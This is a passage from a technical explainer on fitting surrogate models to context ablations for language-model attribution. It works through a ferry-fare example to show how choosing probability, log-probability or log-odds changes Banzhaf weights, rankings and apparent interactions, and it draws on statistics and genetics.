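# Choosing the output scale when fitting surrogates to context ablations: probability, log-probability or log-odds

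## What is measured and fitted when passages are deleted

Context attribution means finding which parts of a prompt led a language model to a particular output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. People often put documents or search results into the prompt with a question, and later want to know which of them the answer depended on. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, pose the task as a counterfactual question about how the model's behaviour would have changed if some of the context had been missing.

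Deleting passages tests which ones caused the model's answer. A passage can state the answer plainly and still score near zero if the model could answer from its training alone. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this causal approach contributive attribution and distinguishes it from corroborative attribution, which looks for passages that support a statement whether or not the model used them. The *ContextCite* method is the main example below.

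### One question and three passages

Suppose somebody asks a model what the Sunday ferry to an island costs, and supplies three passages:

- Fares: "A peak crossing costs £12, an off-peak crossing £7."
- Calendar: "Sunday sailings count as peak."
- Review: "We went over at the weekend and paid a bit more than ten pounds each."

To find out why the model answers "£12", an analyst deletes passages and measures how probable that answer remains. A mask is a vector v with one entry per passage, 1 if the passage is kept and 0 if it is deleted, so v = (1, 0, 1) keeps Fares and Review and deletes Calendar. Some papers use the opposite convention; Liaw and colleagues, for example, use 1 for a deleted part. The answer probability f(v) is the probability the model gives its original answer, "£12", when it sees only the passages that v keeps. Without Fares the model might well prefer another price, but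 the analyst still records only the probability of "£12".

Three passages allow eight masks. Here are invented but plausible values of f(v) for all of them:

| Other passages kept | Fares deleted | Fares kept |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Calendar | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Review | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Calendar and Review | 0.15 | 0.95 |

With Fares alone, the model has two prices and little basis for choosing between them. Calendar helps a lot when the model also has a price list, but hardly at all otherwise. Review gives a rough hint in either case.

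The way passages are deleted changes f. ContextCite cuts the sentences out and joins up what is left. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text with a mask token. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) leaves the text in place and stops the model from attending to it. Cutting sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. In an example from ContextCite's appendix, the context mentions John, then Charlie, then what "he" does, and deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. The fall in f(v) then combines the effect of losing one passage with the effect of changing the meaning of another.

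### The surrogate and its output scale

A table of eight numbers can simply be read. A context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹ masks, so the analyst evaluates f on a small random sample of them and fits a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the answer's score from the mask. The usual surrogate is linear:

h(f(v)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of passages, b is an intercept, and each weight w_i is the score of passage i. The function h is the output scale. The three common choices are the probability f(v) itself, its natural logarithm, and its log-odds, log(f(v)/(1−f(v))).

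| p | log p | log-odds of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −4.60 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.20 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 |

The same change in probability can be large on one scale and small on another. On the logarithmic scale, every doubling is the same size, whether from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Log-odds nearly equal log-probability when p is small, but they are symmetric around 0.5, so they also stretch changes near 1. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 0.09 in probability, 0.10 in log-probability and 2.40 in log-odds. Many papers call log-odds "the logit", but that word is also used for a different quantity, the raw score that a model gives a token before the softmax (the step that turns raw scores into probabilities).

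Papers differ in the scale they use. Liaw and colleagues give log-probability as their example of a measured quantity. For generated text, Kang and colleagues use the negative log-perplexity of the original output, which is its average log-probability per token. Because the output is fixed, its length is the same under every mask, so this average differs from the total log-probability only by a constant factor. ContextCite uses log-odds.

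### The ContextCite procedure

Given a context, a question and the model's answer, ContextCite works as follows.

1. Split the context into passages. The default is sentences, found with an off-the-shelf tokenizer.
2. Draw n masks uniformly from all possible masks. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for every passage, independently.
3. For each mask, build the shortened context, put it in front of the same question, and run the model once to read off the probability of the original answer. If the target is one statement from a longer answer, the earlier part of the answer stays in place and the analyst scores only the statement.
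4. Convert each probability to log-odds. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' reason is that probabilities cannot leave the interval from 0 to 1, while log-odds range over the whole number line and so make a more natural target for regression.
5. Fit the linear surrogate to the n pairs of mask and log-odds with LASSO, a form of least squares that adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights and thereby sets many of them to exactly zero.
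6. Report the weights as attribution scores.

As a side effect of step 3, the second sentence in "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." may not be attributed to any passage, because the first sentence stays in place and already gives the year.

The case for LASSO is that few passages usually matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two. For statements from Llama-3-8B, the 95th percentile was 11 relevant sentences in news summarisation and 6 in question answering over Wikipedia articles, where a context could have hundreds of sentences. With k relevant passages out of d, sparse regression in theory needs on the order of k log d masks, and in their experiments 32 were often enough. The later method of Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry uses a surrogate built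 on attention weights instead, but keeps the coin-toss masks and the log-odds.

In one of ContextCite's examples, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica in January from a context of 98 sentences, and the surrogate is fitted to 32 masks. The two largest weights are 58.1, for a sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula, and 33.9, for one about McMurdo Station. The next weight shown is 3.06, and a passage on ice shelves gets −1.71. These weights are in log-odds, so a weight of 58.1 multiplies the predicted odds of the answer by about 10²⁵. Factors of that size can arise because the probability of a long answer is a product over many tokens. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues plot predicted against actual log-odds, the masks fall into four clusters, one for each way of keeping or deleting the two main sentences. Deleting both lowers the log-odds by about the sum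 of the drops from deleting each alone.

### Additivity and the interaction contrast

That last property is additivity. Effects add on scale h if a single set of weights makes the linear formula exact for every mask. Deleting a passage then changes the score by the same amount whatever else is present. For two passages, write f11 for the answer probability with both kept, f10 and f01 with only one kept, and f00 with neither. The interaction contrast is

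h(f11) − h(f10) − h(f01) + h(f00)

The contrast compares the effect of one passage when the other is present with its effect when the other is absent, and it is zero when the effects add. *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) describes it geometrically. The four combinations of keeping or deleting each passage are the corners of a square, the score is a height above each corner, and the contrast is zero exactly when a flat plane passes through all four heights.

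With more than two passages, every pair has one contrast for each setting of the remaining passages, and full additivity requires all of these contrasts to be zero. A pair's contrasts can differ a good deal. In the ferry example, on the probability scale, the contrast for Fares and Review is 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.21 when Calendar is absent and 0.95 − 0.80 − 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.02 when it is present. Tsang and colleagues would ideally average the squared contrast over all settings of the other features, but the number of settings grows exponentially, so they average over only two, one with all the other features present and one with all of them absent.

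### What a weight means when effects do not add

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry describe a surrogate's coefficient as the effect of ablating the corresponding passage. This description is exact when the passages' effects are additive. Otherwise, a passage's effect depends on which other passages are present, but the regression still returns only one number for it.

The Banzhaf value of passage i is the average change in score from keeping it, taken over all 2^(d−1) settings of the other passages. It comes from the theory of voting games, where it measures how much a voter's presence changes the outcome. Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) prove in *Kernel Banzhaf* that unpenalised least squares over all masks gives each passage exactly this value as its weight. If a kept passage is coded as +½ and a deleted one as −½, any two passages have equal codes in half of the masks and opposite codes in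 the other half. Their columns are therefore orthogonal, and least squares can work out each weight from its own column alone. The weight of passage i is the mean score over the masks that keep it minus the mean score over the masks that delete it. Everything else in the context is present equally often in both groups and cancels.

The argument does not assume that effects add. The result also holds for a surrogate with 0/1 masks and an intercept, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing*, crediting Hammer and Holzman (1992). A fit to a random sample of coin-toss masks estimates the same averages. When there are few parts, no sampling is necessary. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025), a study of anchoring bias in language models, splits each prompt into four fields and computes the exact Banzhaf value of the field that holds the anchor, with log-probability as the score.

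Calendar's effects on the probability of "£12" in the four settings are 0.01, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.35. Its weight is their mean, 0.23, but none of the four effects is about that size. The weights on the probability scale (0.59 for Fares, 0.23 for Calendar, 0.17 for Review) look orderly, and the fit accounts for about 90% of the variance of f across the eight masks, but it predicts a probability of −0.13 for the question with no passages.

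*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies the deletion of training examples, but the same mathematics applies to deleting passages. It splits the score into a part for each single unit, each pair, each triple and so on. The best linear fit recovers the single-unit parts exactly, and its squared error is the total size of all the other parts. Evidence of interaction is therefore in the residuals, not in the weights. In the limit of many masks, LASSO takes the same averages, moves each towards zero by a fixed amount, and sets to zero any that are smaller than that amount.

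The averages depend on how the analyst draws the masks. If passages are kept with a probability other than one half, the best linear fit gives weighted Banzhaf values, as Marichal and Mathonet (2010) show in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. When the probability is one half, a typical mask removes about half of the context, so a ContextCite weight describes a passage's average effect in heavily cut prompts. This may differ from the passage's effect in the full prompt that produced the answer.

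### Same masks, different answers

A Banzhaf value is an average of differences, so it depends on the units of those differences. Below are the exact Banzhaf values for the ferry example on each scale, along with the contrast between Fares and Review when Calendar is absent, all computed from the same eight probabilities.

| | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fares | 0.59 | 2.68 | 4.08 |
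| Calendar | 0.23 | 0.63 | 1.48 |
| Review | 0.17 | 1.30 | 1.84 |
| Contrast, Fares and Review | +0.21 | −1.61 | −1.15 |

Calendar ranks above Review on the probability scale but below it on the log-probability and log-odds scales. Review is distinctive in raising a very unlikely answer from 0.01 to 0.10, which is a small difference but a large ratio. The contrast for Fares and Review also changes sign, so the two passages appear to reinforce each other in probability but to be partly redundant in log-probability or log-odds.

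Leave-one-out scores, which compare the full prompt with the prompt minus one passage, rank the passages the same way on all three scales. The answer probability is 0.15 without Fares, 0.60 without Calendar and 0.80 without Review, and any increasing transform keeps those numbers in the same order. A surrogate averages over many starting points, some at 0.02 and some at 0.6, and the output scale determines how much a change at each of them counts, so its ranking can depend on the scale.

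The choice of scale also changes rankings on real models. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, scored prompt tokens for 120 questions with the language model OLMoE-1B-7B, holding everything fixed except the quantity to be explained. Probability and log-probability gave rankings with a Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between two orderings, 1 if they are identical) of only 0.47, and on average their top five tokens overlapped by 43%. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which follows the model's gradients along a path from a blank input and deletes nothing, so these figures do not carry over directly to ablation surrogates. But an analyst with the ferry results faces the same choice of scale when reporting whether Calendar or Review mattered more, and whether Fares and Review reinforce or duplicate each other. Running more masks will not settle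 it, because all eight are already in the table.

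## How limits on probability create apparent interactions

Part of the disagreement between scales comes from saturation. Near 0 or 1, further evidence barely changes a probability, so the effect of one passage depends on how far the other passages have already moved the probability. The interaction contrast on the probability scale will therefore differ from zero even if the model gives each passage the same weight regardless of what else is in the context.

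One can isolate how the limits on probability create apparent interactions by starting with passages whose effects add exactly in log-odds and converting the totals to probabilities. The sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), does this conversion because it is the inverse of the log-odds function.

### Two pairs of passages that add in log-odds

In case 1, the answer's log-odds are −3 with neither passage present, and each passage adds 4. In case 2, the log-odds start at −6, and each passage adds 3.

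| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with neither, one, both | −3, 1, 5 | −6, −3, 0 |
| Probability with neither, one, both | 0.047, 0.731, 0.993 | 0.0025, 0.047, 0.500 |
| Contrast in probability | −0.42 | +0.41 |
| Contrast in log-probability | −2.43 | −0.60 |
| Contrast in log-odds | 0 | 0 |

In case 1, the first passage raises the probability by 0.68. The second can then add at most 0.27, and adds 0.26. An analyst who saw only the probabilities would probably call these passages redundant, meaning that either one is enough for the answer. In case 2, the first passage adds 0.045 and the second adds 0.45, and the same analyst would probably call them jointly necessary, meaning that they support the answer only when both are present. The difference comes mostly from the starting point. If the two passages from case 1 start from log-odds of −6 instead of −3, their probability contrast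 changes from −0.42 to +0.64.

Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, explains the mechanism with a house purchase. Suppose liking a house is worth $200,000 to a buyer and its investment value another $50,000. The buyer would pay the sum of the two, and neither affects the other. But a buyer who loves the house will almost certainly buy it anyway, so a slightly better investment hardly changes the probability of buying. Simonsohn calls this a mechanical interaction, as opposed to a conceptual one, in which the variables influence each other.

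Simonsohn adds that the underlying cause is the nonlinearity, although the bounds make the problem easy to picture. This is why log-probability has the problem too, even though it has only an upper limit. A one-sided limit is enough to create an interaction, as in Tsang and colleagues' example of ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which returns the sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. No sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ can reproduce it.

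An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing transform of the output makes it vanish. Both cases above were constructed so that log-odds does this. Real passages need not add in log-odds, and some interactions remain on every scale. Psychologists face the same question with the truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more if they have heard it before. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* compares the interaction of repetition and plausibility on the probability scale and on an unbounded latent scale, and warns that factors can add on one and interact on the other. In causal inference, Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log-probability and log-odds, so a report that two passages do not interact is incomplete without the scale.

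### What an additive fit does with these cases

An additive surrogate for two passages has three parameters (an intercept and two weights) to fit the outputs for four masks, so least squares can leave only one pattern of error. The errors have one sign for the masks that keep both passages or neither, and the opposite sign for the masks that keep only one. All four errors have the same size, a quarter of the interaction contrast.

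| | Probability | Log-probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: weight of each passage | 0.47 | 1.52 | 4 |
| Case 1: predicted probability with both | 1.10 | 1.82 | 0.993 |
| Case 1: R² | 0.91 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Case 2: weight of each passage | 0.25 | 2.65 | 3 |
| Case 2: predicted probability with neither | −0.10 | 0.003 | 0.0025 |
| Case 2: R² | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

In case 1, the fit in probability predicts 1.10 when both passages are present, even though its R² of 0.91 would satisfy many analysts. R² is the share of the variance that the fit accounts for. The fit in log-probability is worse. The first passage added raises the log-probability by 2.74 and the second by only 0.31, so the best additive fit predicts a probability of 1.82 when both are present. In case 2, the log-probability fit is almost perfect, because the probabilities are small for three of the four masks and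 log-probability nearly equals log-odds there. So a good fit in log-probability on one question is weak evidence of a good fit on another, where the answer may be much more probable.

### The sign rule

Let η be the log-odds with neither passage, p = σ(η) the corresponding probability, and a and b the two effects in log-odds. For a small change t,

σ(η + t) ≈ σ(η) + σ′(η)t + ½σ″(η)t²

Substituting t = a + b, a, b and 0 into the contrast cancels the constant and linear terms. What remains is ½σ″(η)[(a + b)² − a² − b²], or σ″(η)ab. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1−p) and its second derivative is p(1−p)(1−2p), so

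contrast in probability ≈ p(1−p)(1−2p)ab

For two supporting passages, the apparent interaction is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above one half. It is largest in magnitude when p is about 0.21 or 0.79.

Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, derive a general formula for logistic regression that reduces to the expression above when the model contains no product term. Their measure of interaction is the interaction contrast when both variables are yes-or-no. They cite an earlier review which found that none of 72 economics articles using interaction terms in nonlinear models interpreted the coefficient correctly. *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models* concludes that a statistically significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for two variables to interact meaningfully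 in their influence on the probability.

The approximation is reliable only for small effects. Case 1 starts at p = 0.047, below one half, so the formula would give a positive contrast. The actual contrast is negative because an effect of 4 in log-odds raises the probability above one half. For effects of any size, if two supporting passages add in log-odds, their probability contrast is negative when f11 + f00 is greater than 1, positive when it is less than 1, and zero when it equals 1. The sum is 1.04 in case 1 and 0.50 in case 2.

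The proof uses the log-odds m halfway between "neither" and "both", and the identity

σ(m + t) + σ(m − t) = 1 + sinh(m)/(cosh(m) + cosh(t))

The contrast is this sum at t = (a + b)/2 minus the same sum at t = (a − b)/2. When a and b have the same sign, the first t is further from zero, so the fraction is closer to zero there. The contrast then has the opposite sign to m, which is positive exactly when f11 + f00 exceeds 1.

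For log-probability, the same expansion applies to log σ(η), which has slope 1 − p and second derivative −p(1−p):

contrast in log-probability ≈ −p(1−p)ab

The curve of log-probability against log-odds bends downwards everywhere, so two supporting passages that add in log-odds always look partly redundant in log-probability, on both sides of p = 0.5 and however large their effects. The distortion is strongest around p = 0.5 and negligible if the answer stays very improbable under every mask. This matters for methods that search for interactions on a log-probability scale, as Kang and colleagues do for generated text. If the answer's probability rises well above zero, a negative interaction between two supporting passages may come entirely from this curvature.

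The rule also helps explain why Fares and Review, with Calendar absent, had a positive contrast in probability (+0.21) but a negative one in log-odds. If their effects had added in log-odds, the two together would have raised the probability of "£12" to 0.83, and the probability contrast would have been +0.44. The actual probability was 0.60, so the passages together had less effect than additive log-odds predict. Their probability contrast is positive only because the answer's probability starts close to zero.

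Simonsohn gives an example in the opposite direction. The log-odds are x₁ + x₂ + 0.25x₁x₂, so the variables reinforce each other on that scale. But raising x₁ from 0 to 1 increases the probability by less when x₂ is 2 than when x₂ is 1, a contrast of −0.08.

Sign changes like these also occur in laboratory data. *Changes in gene expression predictably shift and switch genetic interactions* reports that interactions between the same pairs of mutations changed from positive to negative as the gene's expression level increased. A label such as "synergistic" would therefore have depended on the expression level at which a pair was measured.

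### When one passage supports the answer and the other opposes it

If one passage raises the log-odds and the other lowers them, ab is negative and every sign above flips. In both examples in the table, the supporting passage adds 3 to the log-odds and the opposing passage subtracts 2.

| | Start at −1 | Start at +2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.269 | 0.881 |
| Supporting only | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Opposing only | 0.047 | 0.500 |
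| Both | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| Contrast in probability | −0.16 | +0.34 |
| Contrast in log-probability | +1.17 | +0.52 |

When the log-odds start at +2, the supporting passage adds 0.11 to the probability on its own and 0.45 when the opposing passage is present. The increase is larger in the second case because the opposing passage lowers the probability from near 1, which leaves more room for it to rise. A passage on an unrelated point would produce the same numbers if it also added 3 to the log-odds, so the difference doesn't show that the supporting passage rebuts the opposing one, for example by correcting a claim in it. When the log-odds start at −1, the supporting passage adds 0.61 on its own and 0.45 when the opposing passage is present, so the opposing passage appears to weaken it.

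On the log-probability scale, the contrast for such a pair is always positive, so apparent rebuttals should occur wherever the context contains evidence on both sides. For two opposing passages, ab is positive and the original rule applies, but the interpretation is different. Their contrast in log-probability is negative, which means that each passage lowers the score more when the other is present, so they appear to reinforce each other.

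### More than two passages

Suppose case 2 has four passages instead of two, and each adds 3 to a starting log-odds of −6. The probabilities with zero to four passages are 0.0025, 0.047, 0.5, 0.953 and 0.998. The contrast for any pair is +0.41 when the other two passages are absent, 0 when one of them is present, and −0.41 when both are.

Because these contrasts average to zero, adding terms for all six pairs to a surrogate fitted to all 16 masks would not improve the fit. The additive fit accounts for 92% of the variance in probability, and the remaining 8% comes entirely from three-way interactions. An analyst might well conclude that the passages interact in groups of three, even though each adds 3 to the log-odds regardless of the others. Squaring the contrasts before averaging, as Tsang and colleagues do, prevents the cancellation, but on the probability scale it would make every pair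 appear to interact.

In general, the contrast for k passages with small effects is approximately the k-th derivative of the sigmoid times the product of the k effects. Each derivative is zero only at isolated points, if anywhere, so a sigmoid of a sum generally has interactions of every order on the probability scale. The two-way and four-way terms vanish in this example because it is symmetric.

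Geneticists, who call interactions epistasis, have studied this problem in detail because they also measure combinations of parts that are present or absent. Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, simulated five mutations with purely additive effects, passed the totals through a gently saturating curve, and analysed the output as if it were linear. The analysis returned interactions up to the fourth order, including one among mutations one, two, four and five that looked quite specific.

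The wrong scale can also obscure real interactions. A further simulation included both real interactions and a saturating curve. The interaction coefficients extracted without correcting for the curve agreed poorly with the true ones (R² = 0.242). Estimating the curve and undoing it raised R² to 0.928.

Spurious interactions also increase the amount of data needed to fit a surrogate. In *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023) describe a kind of uncertainty principle, by which a function that is large for only a few inputs cannot also be a sum of only a few interaction terms. Monotonically increasing nonlinear transforms tend to produce such functions, which then take more measurements to learn by least squares. An answer's probability is a function of this kind when the answer is likely under a few masks and nearly impossible under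 the rest. Kang and colleagues rely on the scores of deep networks having few important interactions, mostly of low order. Scores that are sparse in this way as log-probabilities need not be as sparse as probabilities.

*Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) makes a related recommendation, to first capture as much of the nonlinearity as possible with a single function and then model only the remainder with low-order interactions. This is more effective than using interaction terms alone, which can represent any nonlinear function of an additive trait but only as a long, possibly infinite, sum.

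### Deleting one passage from a full context

In practice, saturation affects leave-one-out scores most, because the model is usually most certain when it has the full context. Suppose the log-odds start at −2 and each passage adds 2. The table shows the effect of deleting one passage from contexts of different sizes.

| Passages in context | Probability in full context | Drop in probability | Drop in log-probability | Drop in log-odds |
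|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 1.434 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.566 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.9975 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 2 |

With five passages, the drops in probability from deleting each one separately add up to about 0.01, although the passages together raised the probability by 0.88. Taking logarithms does not help, since log p is almost exactly −(1−p) when p is close to 1. If the answer stays nearly certain after a passage is deleted, the drop on either scale is about (1−p)(e^w − 1), where w is the passage's effect in log-odds. For a given w, the drop is therefore proportional to 1−p, the small probability left for other answers before the deletion.

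This problem is smaller with coin-toss masks because they usually delete several passages at once. In the five-passage context, a surrogate fitted to the probabilities under all 32 masks gives each passage a weight of 0.16, about 75 times its leave-one-out score.

Within one context, as in the ferry example, all three scales rank the single deletions in the same order. The choice of scale matters when someone compares drops between contexts or applies a fixed threshold, such as the factor of two that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used to count relevant sentences. In case 1, deleting either passage lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.731, a factor of only 1.36. Neither passage would count as relevant, although each multiplies the odds by about 55 and deleting both divides the probability by 21. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that few sentences are relevant could therefore be partly an undercount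 in contexts that make the same point several times.

Saturation can even hide all differences between cases. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020), a neural network gave several image crops probabilities of practically 1. To choose the best crop, the paper ranked them by log-odds, which still differed.

Someone who wants to know whether removing one document would change the model's answer can correctly conclude from the small drop in probability that it would not. Simonsohn makes the same point about texting the parents of students who miss homework. If a strong student was going to get an A anyway, the message does not raise the chance of an A. It may still make the student more involved in the class, but the ceiling on grades makes that effect hard to measure.

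### Saturation in a plot of fitted against actual values

A plot of the actual values (vertical axis) against the surrogate's predictions (horizontal axis) shows the problem. If the fit is perfect, all points lie on the diagonal. In case 1, on the probability scale, the predictions for neither, one and both passages are 0.15, 0.63 and 1.10, and the actual values are 0.05, 0.73 and 0.99. The points lie below, above and then below the diagonal, so they form an arch. In case 2, the predictions are −0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, and the actual values are 0.00, 0.05 and 0.50, so the curve sags. The four-passage example covers the whole range, and its points form an S. Its predictions run from −0.20 to 1.20, while the actual values flatten out near 0 and 1.

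Sailer and Harms use this kind of plot to distinguish a wrong scale from interactions between particular mutations. To make predictions, they add up each mutation's average effect over all backgrounds, which corresponds to its Banzhaf weight in an additive surrogate. In their simulations, a nonlinear scale bent the points into a curve, whereas such interactions scattered them. Five of the seven published experimental data sets they examined showed a curve, three below additivity and two above it.

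Two passages give too few points to tell whether a bend comes from the wrong scale or from a real interaction between them. With more passages, the analyst can compare masks that keep different passages but have nearly the same prediction. If a wrong scale is the only problem, their actual values will also be nearly the same. If those values differ greatly, the particular combination of passages matters, unless the weights are badly estimated. Measurement noise, a common cause of scatter in biology, is a less likely explanation here because rerunning a language model on the same shortened prompt gives the same probability, up to small numerical differences.

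## Which scale makes effects add

Effects can add on one scale and not on another, so an analyst needs a reason, based on how the passages combine to produce the answer, to expect additivity on the scale they fit. Suppose the answer has probability 0.05 with neither of two passages and 0.20 with either one alone. These numbers do not determine the probability with both. Assuming additivity gives a different value on each scale, because setting the interaction contrast to zero assumes a different rule for how the passages combine.

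| Scale | Effects add when | Predicted probability with both | Question a passage's weight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(1−p) | each passage can produce the answer independently | 0.33 | By what factor does the passage cut the chance of not getting the answer? |
| Probability | the passages open mutually exclusive routes to the answer | 0.35 | How many percentage points does the passage add? |
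| Log-odds | the passages are independent evidence, combined by Bayes' rule | 0.54 | How strongly does the passage favour the answer over everything else? |
| Log-probability | each passage multiplies the chance of success | 0.80 | How many times more probable does the passage make the answer? |

If the measured probability with both parts of the context present were 0.5, an analyst would report strong reinforcement in probability, near-additivity in log-odds, and partial redundancy in log-probability.

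### Independent evidence

Let H be the hypothesis that a certain answer is correct, and let E₁ and E₂ be two passages. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of H by one factor for each passage:

P(H | E₁, E₂) / P(not H | E₁, E₂) = P(H)/P(not H) × P(E₁ | H)/P(E₁ | not H) × P(E₂ | H)/P(E₂ | not H)

This holds if the passages are independent of each other both when H is true and when H is false. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The prior log-odds become the surrogate's intercept, and each passage's weight is the logarithm of its factor.

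Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a manuscript from the Second World War, illustrates this with made-up statistics about a man's death. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. This man died in bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Those facts are 2.67, 2.4 and 10 times as common among men who die of heart failure as among other men, so multiplying the prior odds by these factors gives 16 to 1. Turing does the calculation in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm, so the factors add instead. The three facts contribute 4.3, 3.8 and 10, the prior contributes −6, and the total is 12.1.

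Passages in a prompt often violate the independence condition. If two reviews take their figure from the same brochure, the second adds nothing once the first is known, so its factor falls to 1. The contrast in log-odds is then negative, and the analyst is right to call the reviews redundant.

A language model need not follow Bayes' rule. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that models raised their confidence as the rule requires when the evidence was true, but departed from Bayesian assumptions with other types of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats a model's log-odds as the sum of a prior term and a likelihood term. It needs a discount to match how models learn from examples in the prompt, because the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. With such a discount, similar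 passages have negative contrasts even in log-odds.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares two candidate answers at a time. If a source that is right with probability r names one of them, a Bayesian reader adds log(r/(1−r)) to its log-odds against the other, and adds more if a mistaken source would have been unlikely to name that particular answer. A source that is right nine times in ten adds 2.2, plus another 2.3 if only one mistake in ten would take this form. The paper's law for actual models has an extra parameter, a:

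final log-odds = (1 + a) × prior log-odds + evidence term

A Bayesian reader has a = 0. When a is not zero, the passage also scales the model's existing preference. Suppose a second passage acts in the same way on the result of the first. If the prior log-odds are m and the first passage's evidence term is t, the interaction contrast between the passages is a²m + at, which is generally not zero.

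A large weight in log-odds also doesn't guarantee that the evidence was good. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures in decibans how far evidence moves each model from its starting belief. The model whose belief moved furthest, Qwen3 without its thinking mode, also had the worst Brier score, a measure of error in probability forecasts.

### Steps that must all succeed

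Effects add on the log-probability scale when p = p₀ × m₁ × m₂, where p₀ is the probability with neither passage and each m is a passage's multiplier. This happens when the answer depends on several steps and each passage raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

In the ferry example, the effects of Fares and Calendar on the probability of "£12" nearly multiply, because the model needs both the prices and the rule for Sundays. When Review is absent, Fares alone multiplies the probability by 30 and Calendar alone doubles it. If the effects multiplied exactly, the two together would multiply it by 60, but they multiply it by 80. The contrast in log-probability is 0.29 without Review and only 0.05 with it. In log-odds, the contrast is 1.53 without Review and 2.08 with it.

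So the effects of two passages can add almost perfectly in log-probability even though one passage barely raises the probability without the other. Without the price list, the calendar doubles the probability, but only from 0.01 to 0.02. An analyst would be wrong here to read "no interaction in log-probability" as "each passage works on its own".

*Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case from medicine, using data on a blood-pressure treatment that multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. The treatment lowered the risk by 0.006 in the group with a baseline risk of 15 in 1,000 and by 0.080 in the group with a baseline risk of 2 in 10. Of the measures the paper compares, only the risk ratio was the same in both groups.

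The effects of passages that oppose an answer can also multiply. If each of two corrections independently eliminates the answer with probability 0.6, one correction leaves 40% of the original probability and both leave 16%. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, make the corresponding argument for treatments that can prevent an illness by themselves.

When passages support the answer, multiplying their effects can predict a probability above 1. If the probability is 0.05 with neither passage and 0.715 with either one alone, the multiplicative rule predicts 10.2 with both. The effects of supporting passages therefore cannot add in log-probability when each passage alone makes a previously unlikely answer probable.

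Log-probability can still be the right scale for the question. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani et al., 2026) divides the probability of the response given the full prompt by its probability when one prompt token could have been anything, and uses the logarithm of that ratio as the token's score. The denominator is an average over the whole vocabulary, with each substitute weighted by how probable it is in that position. The score gives the factor by which the token raised the probability of the response, and this factor is meaningful whether or not the tokens' effects add.

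Of the three scales, only log-probability is additive across the tokens of the answer, though this does not make it additive across the passages of the context. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a passage's least-squares weight for the whole answer is the sum of its weights for the individual tokens, even when the passages interact.

### Separate ways of reaching the answer

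Now suppose that each passage states the answer outright, so that either one may be enough. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, describes a standard model for such cases, the noisy-OR. Each cause has some probability of being sufficient by itself, and that probability does not depend on which other causes are present. The effect fails to occur only if every cause fails:

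1 − p = (1 − p₀)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)

Here p₀ is the background chance of the answer and each q is the chance that a passage produces it. Taking logarithms makes log(1−p) a sum. *Learning noisy-OR Bayesian Networks with Max-Product Belief Propagation* (2023) writes each failure probability as exp(−θ), so the θs add.

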